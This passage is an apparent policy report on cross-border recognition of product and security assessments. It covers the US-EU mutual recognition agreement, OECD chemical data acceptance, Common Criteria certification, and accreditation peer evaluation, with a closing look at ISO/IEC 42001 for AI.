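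According to OSHA, the European Commission asked it in 2008 to accept manufacturers' declarations and called the American laboratory system a technical barrier to trade. This request went much further than the 1998 annex, because products could have reached workplaces without any independent test. OSHA refused in December 2010. Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system* quotes the agency's head calling the existing system "reliable and cost-effective". Chase and Pelkmans report that OSHA had studied the question for two years and was not convinced by the evidence that Europe's approach reduced risk equally well. The European engineering association Orgalim (2023) was still campaigning for an agreement under which OSHA could recognise European laboratories, which the 1998 annex had promised.

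Correia de Brito and colleagues write that the annex on boats has not operated since 2006, while Chase and Pelkmans count it among three working annexes. Jacques Pelkmans is an author of both studies. The first claim is probably the better guide because it is more specific and came a year later. A later EU proposal for a new agreement, described in European Boating Industry's *European Commission publishes proposal for conformity assessment agreement with US*, also covers boats. That does not settle whether the old annex is idle, because the proposal also covers electromagnetic compatibility, where the old annex works.

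Institutional differences hindered mutual recognition for medical devices. In Europe, private companies assess devices and their manufacturers' quality systems, whereas FDA mostly did this work itself. TACD cites findings by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that FDA's conflict-of-interest rules were more comprehensive than those for European assessors, and that in 1996 Europe's system was too unfinished for a meaningful comparison. The annex limited the exchange of product evaluations to certain lower-risk devices and left FDA the final decision, but it still did not work. Regulators turned to worldwide forums on common guidelines and application formats, which Chase and Pelkmans consider quite successful. *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector*, from the trade policy think tank ECIPE, calls attempts to bridge the differences basically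 fruitless because companies still had to repeat clinical tests. These assessments are compatible, since a shared application form can reduce paperwork without removing the need for a second trial.

### Why medicines took two decades

Good manufacturing practice is the set of rules for how a factory makes medicines, such as how it cleans its equipment and controls each batch. Regulators check compliance by visiting the factory. FDA began discussing an agreement on these visits with the European Commission in 1988. One reason it wanted an agreement, FDA explained in *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998), was that it could send its own inspectors to riskier places if it could rely on European inspectors for European factories.

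Under the annex, a French inspector would visit a French factory and the French authority would send the report to FDA. For a medicine already on sale, it would normally do so within 60 days of a request. FDA would normally endorse the report. If the report was inconsistent or the medicine turned out to be defective, FDA could ask for an explanation or a new inspection, and could ultimately inspect the factory itself.

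The French inspector would apply French and European rules, so FDA had to decide whether the whole French system was equivalent to its own. The annex lists what to examine: legal powers, protection against conflicts of interest, training and staffing, how inspectors prepare and report, whether the authority enforces its findings, and how it handles defects and recalls. The two sides would exchange reports, train together and inspect factories jointly. TACD complained that such criteria test whether an authority can pull a dangerous product from the market, but not whether it does. That is partly unfair, since the annex also requires "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance", but it does not define what pattern would be enough.

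FDA had to evaluate 15 countries in three years with no additional money. GAO estimated that the evaluation would take at least $10 million and more than 125 employees, according to TACD. By early 2001 FDA admitted that it could finish only one country, the United Kingdom, before the November deadline. It blamed a shortage of resources and poor cooperation from European regulators. Nobody had settled who would translate the inspection reports, possibly hundreds of them.

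The annex then went unused for more than a decade. Negotiators revived the idea during talks on a broader transatlantic trade agreement, and according to a Commission report quoted in *End of TTIP*, a deal on inspections by January 2017 was "under consideration". The broader talks collapsed, but the two sides still agreed on inspections and amended the annex in early 2017.

Under the amendment, FDA had to find that an authority was capable of inspections that met American requirements, a test Congress had written into law in 2012. It no longer had to find that two regulatory systems were equivalent. FDA had also found a cheaper way to gather evidence. European authorities already audited one another, with inspectors from two countries examining the authority of a third, and from 2014 FDA sent observers to these audits. It also reviewed each country's laws and inspection reports itself. The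 EU assessed FDA in turn and accepted it in June 2017.

Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with eight countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The FDA accepted the others in batches, reaching all 28 when it added Slovakia on 11 July 2019. From then on, European importers no longer had to retest every batch of medicine from the United States. In 2023 the two sides extended recognition to veterinary medicines. The amendment had left human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma for a later decision.

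The number of accepted authorities is a poor measure of how many inspections the agreement saves. The agreement saves an inspection only when one side would otherwise have visited a factory in the other's territory, and even then regulators keep the right to inspect it themselves. As early as 1998, FDA told a worried commenter that the agreement "may or may not" replace some of its inspections.

### Four explanations for the pattern

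Chase and Pelkmans put much of the blame on trade officials who pushed recognition onto regulators. They argue that American regulators saw this as a loss of control, and that regulators should therefore design such arrangements themselves. Their explanation fits OSHA better than FDA. FDA says it led the talks on both of its annexes, got its views into the general articles and secured its own vote, yet both annexes stalled. Independence gives a regulator the power to refuse recognition, but it doesn't explain why the FCC agreed to it.

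The risk of harm explains more. The two annexes that worked best are the two with the least risk of harm. Stray radio signals are usually a nuisance, while a contaminated medicine can kill. But there are exceptions outside the agreement. In 2009 American and European aviation regulators agreed to accept each other's airworthiness certifications for Boeing and Airbus planes, even though their governments were fighting over subsidies to both companies. Regulators seem to want more evidence when the danger is greater, and that evidence can weigh against recognition. When industry pressed for recognition of car safety rules, the American road safety regulator studied features such as side-door crash resistance and found European cars less safe, so the effort failed.

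Similar rules also help. In 2004 the United States and the EU concluded a separate agreement on marine equipment, covering 49 types of product. According to Chase and Pelkmans, it works well because both sides had already aligned their rules through the International Maritime Organization. The negotiators chose the products by comparing requirements one product at a time, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the MRA* explains. The telecoms annex works even though American and European rules differed, because a laboratory can learn to test against the other side's limits. Similarity matters more where inspectors apply their own rules, as they do for medicines.

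The trade literature gives less attention to who pays, but an explanation based on cost fits the history of the medicines annex well. In 1998 FDA faced a large upfront bill, while exporters stood to gain much of the benefit. By 2017 the medicines were no less dangerous, but European authorities were doing much of the auditing and FDA could observe. Congress had also given FDA clearer authority, and European supervision, which Chase and Pelkmans suspect was still patchy in the 1990s, had had time to mature. We can't tell from this case how much each change mattered, but it shows that a regulator that accepted no countries for 19 years could accept 28 in less than two years.

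### The OECD system for chemical safety tests

Governments have a binding and working system for accepting each other's chemical safety studies, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. It is based on a decision adopted in 1981 by the Council of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Suppose a German company wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan and has to show how toxic it is to fish. Japan must accept a study from a German laboratory if the laboratory followed both the OECD's guideline for that test and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guideline specifies details such as how long to expose the fish and at what range of doses. The principles govern how a laboratory plans, records and archives a study, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened.

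Each country has a monitoring authority that inspects its laboratories and audits their studies. Teams from other countries periodically visit that authority and watch it at work, much as FDA's observers did in Europe. Countries outside the OECD can join if they pass the same evaluation.

Japan has to accept the German data, but it can draw its own conclusion and ban the pesticide based on the same fish deaths. A promise to accept data is therefore much easier to keep than a promise to admit the product. A government that accepted a foreign evaluation of an AI model would likewise be free to decide for itself what to do about the model. Agreeing on the methods was slow, however, and Chase and Pelkmans call the system a success that took decades.

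In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals work saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. It calculated what companies would have spent on repeat tests, mainly for new industrial chemicals and pesticides, if each country had insisted on its own. It then added other savings from shared work and subtracted the cost of running the programme. Test costs are fairly easy to establish, but the OECD had to guess how many tests countries would have repeated without the system, and the total depends heavily on that guess. The figure also doesn't measure whether laboratories in different countries get the same result from the same chemical.

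### What a binding promise adds

Although both bind governments, the OECD decision became routine while much of the 1998 agreement failed, because governments promised different things under each. Under the 1998 agreement, a government had to accept results only once it was satisfied with the assessors. FDA also promised "good faith efforts" to finish its evaluation, but only as far as its resources allowed, so it could keep accepting nothing without clearly breaching the agreement. In electrical safety, the EU did allege a breach, but it could do no more than withdraw its own concessions.

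The OECD system gives a reluctant government less room to refuse another country's results. The conditions for acceptance are in writing, other countries help judge whether a laboratory's supervisor is competent, and a regulator that wants a test repeated has to explain what was wrong with the original. Because the system is binding, a country can't demand a second fish study merely to give business to its own laboratories. But this works only because the countries had first agreed on how to run the test.

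Recognition does not always need a treaty. The Common Criteria arrangement, which covers security evaluations of computer products, is non-binding. The scheme under which Australia and New Zealand accept each other's product rules is formally only an "arrangement", because Australia's states are parties to it and cannot sign treaties. Domestic laws in both countries give it force. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that when individual Australian jurisdictions banned consumer products without invoking the scheme's exemption procedure, the bans were unenforceable.

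## What happens when security evaluations are recognised across borders?

The OECD system works because laboratories follow a fixed procedure for each chemical test. Evaluating the security of a computer product is harder, because evaluators must also look for weaknesses that nobody has described yet. More than thirty governments still accept certain security evaluations from one another under a non-binding arrangement. This arrangement is probably the closest existing parallel to recognising evaluations of frontier models, and researchers have compared its certificates with flaws later found in the certified products.

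The evaluations follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of products such as routers, operating systems and smart cards. An evaluation usually costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review by a former evaluator at an American laboratory.

### What a certificate covers

Suppose a Swedish company wants to sell a router to a Japanese ministry. The company first writes a security target, a document that lists the security functions it claims for the router and specifies which parts the evaluator will examine. The evaluator checks the router only against this document.

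The company can write its own claims or take them from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. A profile for network devices might require the router to log security events and reject outdated encryption. Profiles let a buyer compare two routers, which is difficult if each manufacturer writes its own claims.

The evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, sets the type and amount of evidence that the company must give the laboratory, according to *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* by Corsec, a certification consultancy. At level 1 the evaluator mostly tests whether the functions work as described. At level 4 the company must also show the evaluator its design and some of its source code, and at level 7 it must support the design with mathematical proof. At a higher level the evaluator checks the company's claims more closely, but the claims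 need not be more ambitious. A level 4 router with a short security target may therefore protect its owner less than a level 2 router with a long one.

The manufacturer chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, which sets up the router by following the manufacturer's own instructions, runs the tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The certification body publishes the security target and a certification report, but the laboratory's full technical report stays confidential.

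The certificate applies to one version of the router in one configuration. If the ministry turns on a feature that was off during the evaluation, or installs a software update, the certificate no longer covers its router. Patel lists continually updated software and AI as open problems for this certification model. An ISO working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2025), has a project on evaluating AI functions.

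Manufacturers can also leave awkward parts of a product outside the boundary of the evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera whose certification report assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, where most buyers would expect an attack. Patel gives the milder example of a product that relies on the customer's own user directory to check passwords. One such assumption may be reasonable, but several together can leave little for the laboratory to examine.

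### What governments promised in 2014

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement spares the Swedish company a second evaluation in Japan. Its participants are government bodies, which join as either issuers or consumers. Issuers, such as Sweden and Japan, have a certification body whose certificates the others accept. Consumers accept certificates but don't issue any that the others recognise. Cyprus joined as a consumer in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority. Consumer status lets a small country use other countries' evaluations without paying for its own laboratories and certifiers.

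Manufacturers gain because they can spread the cost of one evaluation over many markets. atsec (2012), a company that runs evaluation laboratories, points out that a government that wants an evaluation outside the Arrangement has to pay the whole cost itself.

The governments promised each other little in return. Under Article 18, the Arrangement is not legally binding, so Sweden could not take Japan to court for rejecting the router. Members may also decline to recognise a certificate if the product is meant to protect classified information. Governments care most about security in those cases, and the exception probably made it easier for them to sign.

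Recognising a certificate doesn't oblige anyone to buy the product either. The United States requires certification against its own protection profiles for products used in national security systems. A Swedish certificate based on the manufacturer's own claims could be valid in the United States and still not qualify the router for purchase for those systems. Like the OECD countries with their fish studies, members still make their own decisions after accepting a finding.

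Recognition normally stops at level 2. It reaches level 4 only if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories from several countries write together. For example, BSI (2026), Germany's federal cybersecurity office, certified a chip from the German manufacturer Infineon that the laboratory had evaluated at level 6, but the certificate is marked for recognition under the Arrangement only up to level 2. A Japanese buyer can read about the rest of the evaluation, but Japan has not agreed to rely on it.

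### Why they narrowed the scope

The previous text, from May 2000, covered certificates up to level 4 without requiring a joint profile. In September 2012 the Arrangement's management committee proposed the tighter limits. All members agreed that joint profiles would help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results", but two opposed the level 2 limit for certificates not based on one, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *CCRA Vision Statement*. Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* reports that the negotiators produced 17 versions before all 26 members at the time agreed in principle. The new text took effect on 8 September 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

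The members wanted comparable results, presumably because they thought they were not getting them. Gerald Krummeck, who ran a German laboratory, concluded the same in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012). He thought some governments had decided that they could no longer trust other countries' certificates at the levels they used to accept. Krummeck was inferring this from outside the committee, and his company sells the expert evaluations that the new policy made less valuable abroad. But his inference fits the new policy, because at higher levels more depends on how well an evaluator understands a design, which gives a weak laboratory more room to miss something.

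A reader who replied to Krummeck gave a more practical reason. Evaluations were expensive, and so slow that manufacturers had stopped selling or supporting some of the products by the time they ended. The people running the American scheme wanted government buyers to have certified products that were still on the market. Both reasons would lead to shorter evaluations with tests set in advance, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

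Joint profiles are meant to make evaluations comparable by specifying what the laboratory must do. The international group ND iTC maintains a profile for network devices with a mandatory document that sets out test activities, partly so that evaluators, developers and users share an understanding of what gets tested and how deeply. Krummeck objected that products are too complicated for this approach. He compared an evaluator to a doctor, who may start from a checklist but would be useless if allowed to diagnose only the diseases on it.

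The tests in American profiles suggest that Krummeck was too dismissive of checklists. Patel describes a security target that lists twelve combinations of encryption methods for a device. The evaluator tries each one on the device and finds that it supports nine. Interpreting that result takes little expertise, and a second laboratory would very likely get the same one. Krummeck's objection is stronger for flaws that the writers of the profile did not foresee. The reader who replied to him noted that the new approach did not change vulnerability analysis, and argued that some subjectivity was acceptable there.

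Writing the profiles was slow. Helmut Kurth complained in atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013) that none of the 119 profiles on the Arrangement's website had been written in the new collaborative way. Kurth had spent 18 months helping to draft a profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on what an operating system should do, but found it "hard to impossible" to agree on how to check it. One national scheme at first opposed letting evaluators look at the source code of open-source products because this would make evaluations less comparable, even though the code would have provided useful evidence.

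### How members decide whom to trust

A country that wants to issue recognised certificates must first spend two years as a consumer. Experts from existing issuers then carry out a shadow certification, in which they follow the new certification body through at least two evaluations. They can see how it supervises the laboratory, what questions it asks and whether it accepts weak evidence. Other members reassess each issuer about every five years.

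This test is much more demanding than the one for Accountability Agents in the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, whom governments approve on the basis of documents. It resembles how the FDA came to trust European inspectors by observing audits. It also takes up existing issuers' time, which may be one reason only about half of the members issue certificates.

Shadow certification has the same gap as the privacy scheme, because neither requires a second laboratory to evaluate the same product independently. A certification body is also likely to take extra care over an evaluation that foreign experts are watching.

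Kurth thought that the Arrangement, before its 2014 revision, did not specify how competent laboratories and certifiers had to be, and that its oversight was too weak to make results comparable. The revision dealt with the problem mainly by narrowing what members recognise, which protects them from poor evaluations abroad but does not improve those evaluations.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether laboratories agree. Janovsky and colleagues note that laboratories often keep their steps, tools and results confidential, so nobody can repeat an evaluation independently. They add that manufacturers usually return a product to the same laboratory for re-evaluation. Even a long series of certificates for one product may therefore reflect a single team's judgement.

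### The dispute over Europe's commercial certifiers

Some European governments wanted more recognition than the Arrangement offered. Under a separate agreement called SOG-IS, they accept each other's higher-level certificates for certain products, including smart cards. According to BSI, only the national certifiers of Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands could issue the high-level smart card certificates when the agreement took effect. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, reproduced in *TITLE III* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, calls the agreement the most important model of its kind but says it was only partly successful because it included only some EU countries.

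The EU built its own certification scheme, EUCC, on the Common Criteria, and it began operating in February 2025. A certificate issued in one EU country is valid in all the others, so manufacturers no longer have to certify a product several times within the Union. Certification is voluntary, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is working to let manufacturers use it to show compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's binding security law for digital products (ENISA, 2025).

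The technical rules caused little difficulty because the EU scheme uses the same standards as the Arrangement, and ENISA says the scheme's transition rules also follow the Arrangement's. The dispute was about who may issue certificates. The EU scheme allows several certifiers in one country, including private companies. A national accreditation body checks their competence and a national authority supervises them, but members outside Europe had based their trust on government-backed certifiers whose work they had observed.

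They had some reason to worry. Manufacturers can already pick a lenient laboratory, and if they can also choose among competing certifiers, the certifiers who are supposed to catch that leniency may have an incentive to be lenient too. The question was also old. The Common Criteria Portal's *About The Common Criteria* lists policies from 2006 on multiple and commercial certifiers.

European manufacturers stood to lose the most from a split. Eurosmart (2023), a trade association for the digital security industry, called international recognition a "significant uncertainty". It asked EU governments to uphold the Arrangement until the new scheme had an equivalent agreement with the rest of the world.

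In 2025 the two sides reached a compromise under which private companies can still issue certificates, but a government authority has to oversee each one. A certificate can now carry both the EU's label and the Arrangement's, as Infineon's did in 2026. Because BSI is a government body, that case doesn't show how well the compromise works for private certifiers.

The compromise may also reduce the speed that private certifiers were meant to give the EU scheme. The authority repeats much of the certifier's work if it examines each certificate thoroughly, but members outside Europe gain little if it merely signs the certificates off.

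### What later happened to certified products

Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that collected the public documents for every Common Criteria certificate on the official portal, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived. The software matched the products' names, makers and version numbers against the US government's National Vulnerability Database. It found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7% of the total.

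That figure is a minimum. The software could match only 684 certificates (13%) to a product in the database, so for most of the others, the study can't show whether the product is secure or just not named there. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct. The study also counted vulnerabilities in parts of a product that were outside the evaluated boundary. This may be unfair to the evaluators, but it is closer to what a buyer would want to know.

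About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were already public at certification. Some manufacturers had probably fixed them in the certified version, but the certificates don't show which fixes a product includes. But in at least one case, a manufacturer issued an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified.

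The researchers then used rank correlation to test whether more demanding evaluations were associated with fewer or milder vulnerabilities. A rank correlation is 0 if two things are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The correlation between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is practically zero. The correlation between assurance level and the vulnerabilities' average severity was −0.28. Six of the nine individual requirements they examined, including test coverage and vulnerability analysis, had correlations with severity ranging from −0.24 to −0.35.

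Janovsky and colleagues conclude that stricter certification is associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The finding on severity deserves some weight, but the one on numbers does not, because even the strongest correlation was only −0.08. Neither finding shows that evaluation made the products safer, because manufacturers seek high certification levels for particular kinds of product. A simple device with few functions may have less severe flaws than an operating system regardless of how either is evaluated.

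A better test would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, but the study has no vulnerability rates for uncertified products. It finds that the most common types of flaw, such as errors in handling memory, are much the same in certified products as in open-source software. So certification doesn't seem to eliminate any familiar type of flaw, though it could still make each type rarer.

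### The flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

The study left smart cards out of its statistics because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database. Smart cards are also the products that get the most rigorous evaluations. In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), a report from the French security company NinjaLab, revealed a serious flaw in security chips made by Infineon, one of the main smart card suppliers. Someone with physical access could extract a secret key from the chip and copy the device that relied on it. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a popular hardware key for logging in to websites, and estimates that the flaw had existed for 14 years and had gone unnoticed in about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

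Recognition under the Arrangement stops well below those levels, so the case is better evidence about evaluation than about the Arrangement. It is relevant to SOG-IS, under which European governments had agreed to accept each other's high-level smart card certificates. But if those governments had rejected the certificates and repeated the evaluations, they would probably have missed the flaw too, given how many evaluations already had.

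The 80 evaluations were not independent, however. They covered related chips that used the same software from one manufacturer, and if they followed the usual pattern, the same few laboratories did many of them. Roche found the flaw from outside the certification process. Giving up repeat evaluations is therefore a real loss only if the repeat evaluators would have looked in a different way. For the same reason, a second evaluation by a laboratory with the same training and checklist may not be worth its price.

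Countries that recognise a certificate also need to receive warnings about flaws in the certified product. An earlier flaw in Infineon chips, known as ROCA, affected Estonia's identity cards. In June 2017 an Austrian company reported it in a notice that went to all EU members, but the notice named other products and didn't mention Infineon. Estonia's government learned that its cards were vulnerable only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues show that the flaw was hard to connect to the Estonian cards even using the certificates, because the cards used a different certified chip that shared the faulty software. They recommend clearer identifiers, so that a government can trace which certified products contain a component.

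### What defenders reply

After the 2024 disclosure, BSI certified updated versions of three Infineon security chips for computers and said that Germany's identity card was not vulnerable, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. A spokesperson added that BSI had passed on information through the SOG-IS disclosure process and that manufacturers would tell their own customers about updates where necessary. Certifiers can therefore act on a flaw once somebody else has found it, but BSI's response doesn't explain why the evaluations missed this one.

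Roche defends the products more convincingly by pointing out that the attack requires the device itself, expensive equipment and technical skill. Most people who use such keys are protecting themselves against fraudulent websites, and they are still safer with an affected key than with none. A certificate that misses a real flaw can still help buyers choose a better product than they would have otherwise.

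Patel answers that people expect too much of a certificate, which does not guarantee that a product is free of vulnerabilities. That is correct but a weak defence of a scheme that governments use to decide what they may buy. A purchasing officer who sees a certified camera will not usually read the security target to find out whether anyone tested the network connection.

People have argued over whether evaluation is worth the money for almost as long as the scheme has existed. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), a manager at the security company Symantec complained of "going through the motions". Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic, told the same outlet that evaluation had some benefit but was not cost-effective. Smith, a former evaluation engineer interviewed by Jackson in *The Common Criteria* (2007), was sure that evaluation produces more secure products. Smith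 was unsure whether manufacturers got enough for their money, which matters because a scheme helps nobody if they stay away.

Smith's claim is plausible because vulnerability databases can't include the flaws that manufacturers fix before certification. Patel reports that when a product lacks a function its profile requires, the evaluation may have to wait for new software, and the customer then gets a better product. But when a laboratory finds that a router supports nine encryption methods instead of the twelve claimed, the manufacturer can amend the security target, which makes the certificate accurate without changing the router's security.

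## How do accreditation networks decide which certifiers to trust?

Governments in the Common Criteria arrangement watch each other's certifiers at work, which is manageable because only about half of the members issue certificates. Ordinary trade relies on far more assessors. According to ILAC's *Facts & Figures*, the accreditation bodies in one worldwide network accredited more than 114,600 laboratories in 2024. No importing country could visit them all, so accreditation networks work in layers, each examining the one below it.

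### The accreditation pyramid

Suppose an Indian company exports chillies to Germany, and the buyer wants proof that they contain little pesticide. A laboratory in Chennai tests them. NABL, India's accreditation body for laboratories, has visited the laboratory and confirmed it is competent to do this test. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), a regional group of accreditation bodies, has examined NABL. At the top, a global organisation examines APAC using evaluators from other regions, as IAF's *Peer Evaluation Process* explains.

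Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, belongs to the European regional group, EA, which goes through the same examination. DAkkS therefore treats NABL's accreditation as equivalent to its own, and the buyer can rely on the Chennai report as if a German laboratory had written it. Accreditation bodies accredit certifiers as well as laboratories. In 2024 the network for certifiers had 86 accreditation bodies covering 100 economies, according to IAF (2025). It included 14,167 accredited certifiers and verifiers, though that total counts those working in several fields more than once.

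These arrangements don't bind governments, but a 2008 EU regulation does bind authorities in the EU and its close neighbours. They must accept reports and certificates from assessors accredited by any of these countries' national bodies that has passed EA's evaluation (EA, 2026). Other governments can choose to give accreditation legal effect. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) contains a model clause for them, which requires certificates to come from assessors accredited within the global arrangement.

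### What the 2026 merger changed

Until the end of 2025, two organisations headed the international accreditation system. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certifiers of products, people and management systems. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a society registered in New Zealand, replaced both. It has one governing structure and one recognition arrangement, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026).

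Existing accreditations stayed valid, and the six regional groups still run the peer evaluations. IAF and ILAC had already merged much of their work at the global level, and in 2024 a joint committee was handling all their peer evaluation matters. Global ACI's *Newsletter* gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for launching a common mark. ANAB, an American accreditation body, expects the old marks to remain in use until at least January 2029 (*The Transition to Global ACI*). DAkkS (2026) reports that EA, the European group, proposed amendments to the new organisation's constitution in April 2026.

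The merger should save paperwork for accreditation bodies that work with both laboratories and certifiers. But mostly the same people examine the same bodies using the same methods, so a regulator has little reason to trust a certificate more or less than before.

### A peer evaluation, step by step

NABL must undergo a peer evaluation at least every four years. Under the rules APAC (2026) issued in February, the evaluators come from other accreditation bodies, which donate their time, and NABL pays for travel and hotels. APAC avoids using the same team leader twice in a row, and most of the team must normally be new to NABL. NABL may object to proposed evaluators, and nobody may take part if their employer has consulted for NABL in the past three years.

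NABL sends its documents and a self-assessment three months before the evaluators visit. The standard visit lasts seven days. Larger bodies need more evaluators. UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network* describes more than ten evaluators spending at least a week at Britain's accreditation body. EA's 17 evaluations in 2025 took 1,123 person-days, or about 66 each.

The evaluators read a sample of NABL's files to check, for instance, whether it sent a chemist to assess a chemistry laboratory. They also accompany its assessors to at least one assessment for each main type of accreditation, such as testing or calibration, to see whether the assessors ask good questions and notice problems.

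Evaluators see less of the work when they examine a body that accredits certifiers. APAC advises them to watch only the assessment at the certifier's office, so they see the accreditation body question the certifier about its audits but normally don't visit a factory that the certifier audits. Each higher layer of oversight is further from the conduct that the certificate concerns.

APAC also samples specialised fields within each main type, and may take two evaluations, or about eight years, to cover them all. An existing member can add some specialised fields by declaring that it meets the requirements. A committee reviews the declaration, but APAC does not fully examine the new field until the member's next evaluation.

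At the end of the visit, the team presents its findings. A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, while a comment suggests an improvement. For each nonconformity, NABL must find the cause, check how far the problem extends and send evidence that it has fixed it. It normally has one month, which the team leader can extend to three. A panel of at least two people from outside the team leader's organisation then reviews the report, and APAC's members vote on it. The members cannot renew NABL's status until the team and the panel are satisfied that NABL has closed every nonconformity.

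If NABL doesn't fix the problems in time, the members can suspend it for some or all of its work, normally for up to six months. It may then have to stop issuing accreditations under the arrangement and tell its laboratories why. If the members withdraw recognition altogether, NABL also loses its APAC membership and normally can't reapply for two years.

### How often networks suspend a member

Suspensions are rare. EA carried out 78 evaluations from 2016 to 2020 and suspended no accreditation bodies, according to EA (2021). From 2021 to 2025 it carried out 85 and suspended one body, probably Ukraine's NAAU, which lost its signatory status for inspection only in March 2021. According to ILAC's *Signatory Status of NAAU, Ukraine Suspended*, ILAC, the global network, suspended NAAU because EA, the regional network, had done so.

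The count leaves out members that EA removed altogether. EA ended the membership of Belarus's accreditation body in 2023 (EA, 2024) and that of Jordan's in 2024 under its rules on membership fees (EA, 2025). In November 2025 it expelled San Marino's body, which was already suspended, for no longer meeting the membership requirements. The count also leaves out San Marino's suspension, probably because it covers only bodies that had signed the recognition agreement.

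One suspension in 163 evaluations could mean that accreditation bodies are competent and fix their mistakes. The teams do find faults, reporting 106 nonconformities in 2025, about six per evaluation. EA also sent teams outside the normal schedule 12 times in the ten years. But the low number of suspensions could also reflect leniency, because the evaluators' own employers will face the same examination and suspending a national body can devalue the certificates of every laboratory it has accredited. Outsiders can't easily judge which explanation is right because the full reports are usually confidential, although UKAS publishes a summary of its own.

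Accreditation bodies sanction the assessors they supervise more often than EA sanctions accreditation bodies. Between July and September 2026, UKAS fully suspended five organisations and withdrew accreditation from two, according to UKAS's *Sanctions*. UKAS supervises far more organisations than EA does, so these figures don't show that it is stricter. Some suspensions are also unrelated to poor work, as ANAB lists many as voluntary and at least one as financial.

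An Irish case is better evidence that an accreditation body will act against an important client. In June 2023, Ireland's accreditation body audited the National Standards Authority of Ireland, a state agency that also certifies companies. Oireachtas (2023), an Irish parliamentary record, reports that the accreditation body found several nonconformities and suspended some of the agency's certification work the next month. The agency could continue its audits for two common standards if it met certain conditions.

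### Checking the measurement itself

Proficiency testing comes closer to establishing that the Chennai laboratory measures pesticide correctly than even a perfect peer evaluation of NABL would. An organiser sends the same item, or portions of one well-mixed sample, to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the reference value. APAC requires accreditation bodies to make sure that their testing and calibration laboratories take part in its programmes where relevant and practicable.

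Where laboratories report how uncertain their measurements are, the organiser can calculate an En score:

En = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Here x_lab is the laboratory's result and x_ref is the reference value. U_lab and U_ref are their expanded uncertainties. Each is the margin on either side of the value within which the true value should lie about 95% of the time. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory.

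Suppose the Chennai laboratory reports 10.6 ± 0.4 micrograms of pesticide per kilogram, and the reference value is 10.0 ± 0.3. The difference is 0.6, and the combined uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5. En is therefore 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2, so the laboratory fails.

The laboratory's result was only 6% too high, but the laboratory had claimed to be more precise than that. If it had reported the same result as 10.6 ± 0.6, its score would have been about 0.9 and it would have passed. A laboratory can therefore improve its score by stating a wider margin, although a customer who needs to know whether the chillies are below a legal limit may then choose another laboratory. One failure doesn't prove incompetence, because even if both margins are accurate, a good laboratory will fail about one test in twenty by chance.

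Laboratories may also take more care than usual when they know a sample is a test, just as certifiers may when foreign experts are watching. But the sample lets accreditation bodies compare a laboratory's answer directly with a reference value, which they can't do through peer evaluation.

### Certifying an organisation's procedures

Many certifiers audit management systems and don't measure anything comparable. They examine how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects mistakes. ISO 9001, the best-known standard of this kind, covers quality management. A factory that makes a poor product can still hold an ISO 9001 certificate if it manages its work as the standard requires.

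A proficiency test for these auditors would be hard to design. Two auditors who visit a factory a month apart will interview different people and read different records. If one finds three problems and the other finds none, there is no reference value to show who was right. An organiser could send several certifiers to the same company, but this would be costly and the company might fix problems between visits. Accreditation bodies therefore judge certifiers mainly by their procedures and staff, and by watching some audits.

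ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. A certified organisation must have an AI policy and name the people responsible for it. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The organisation decides which risks are acceptable, and the certificate may cover only part of its business. A recruitment agency that screens CVs with AI can hold the same kind of certificate as a company that builds frontier models.

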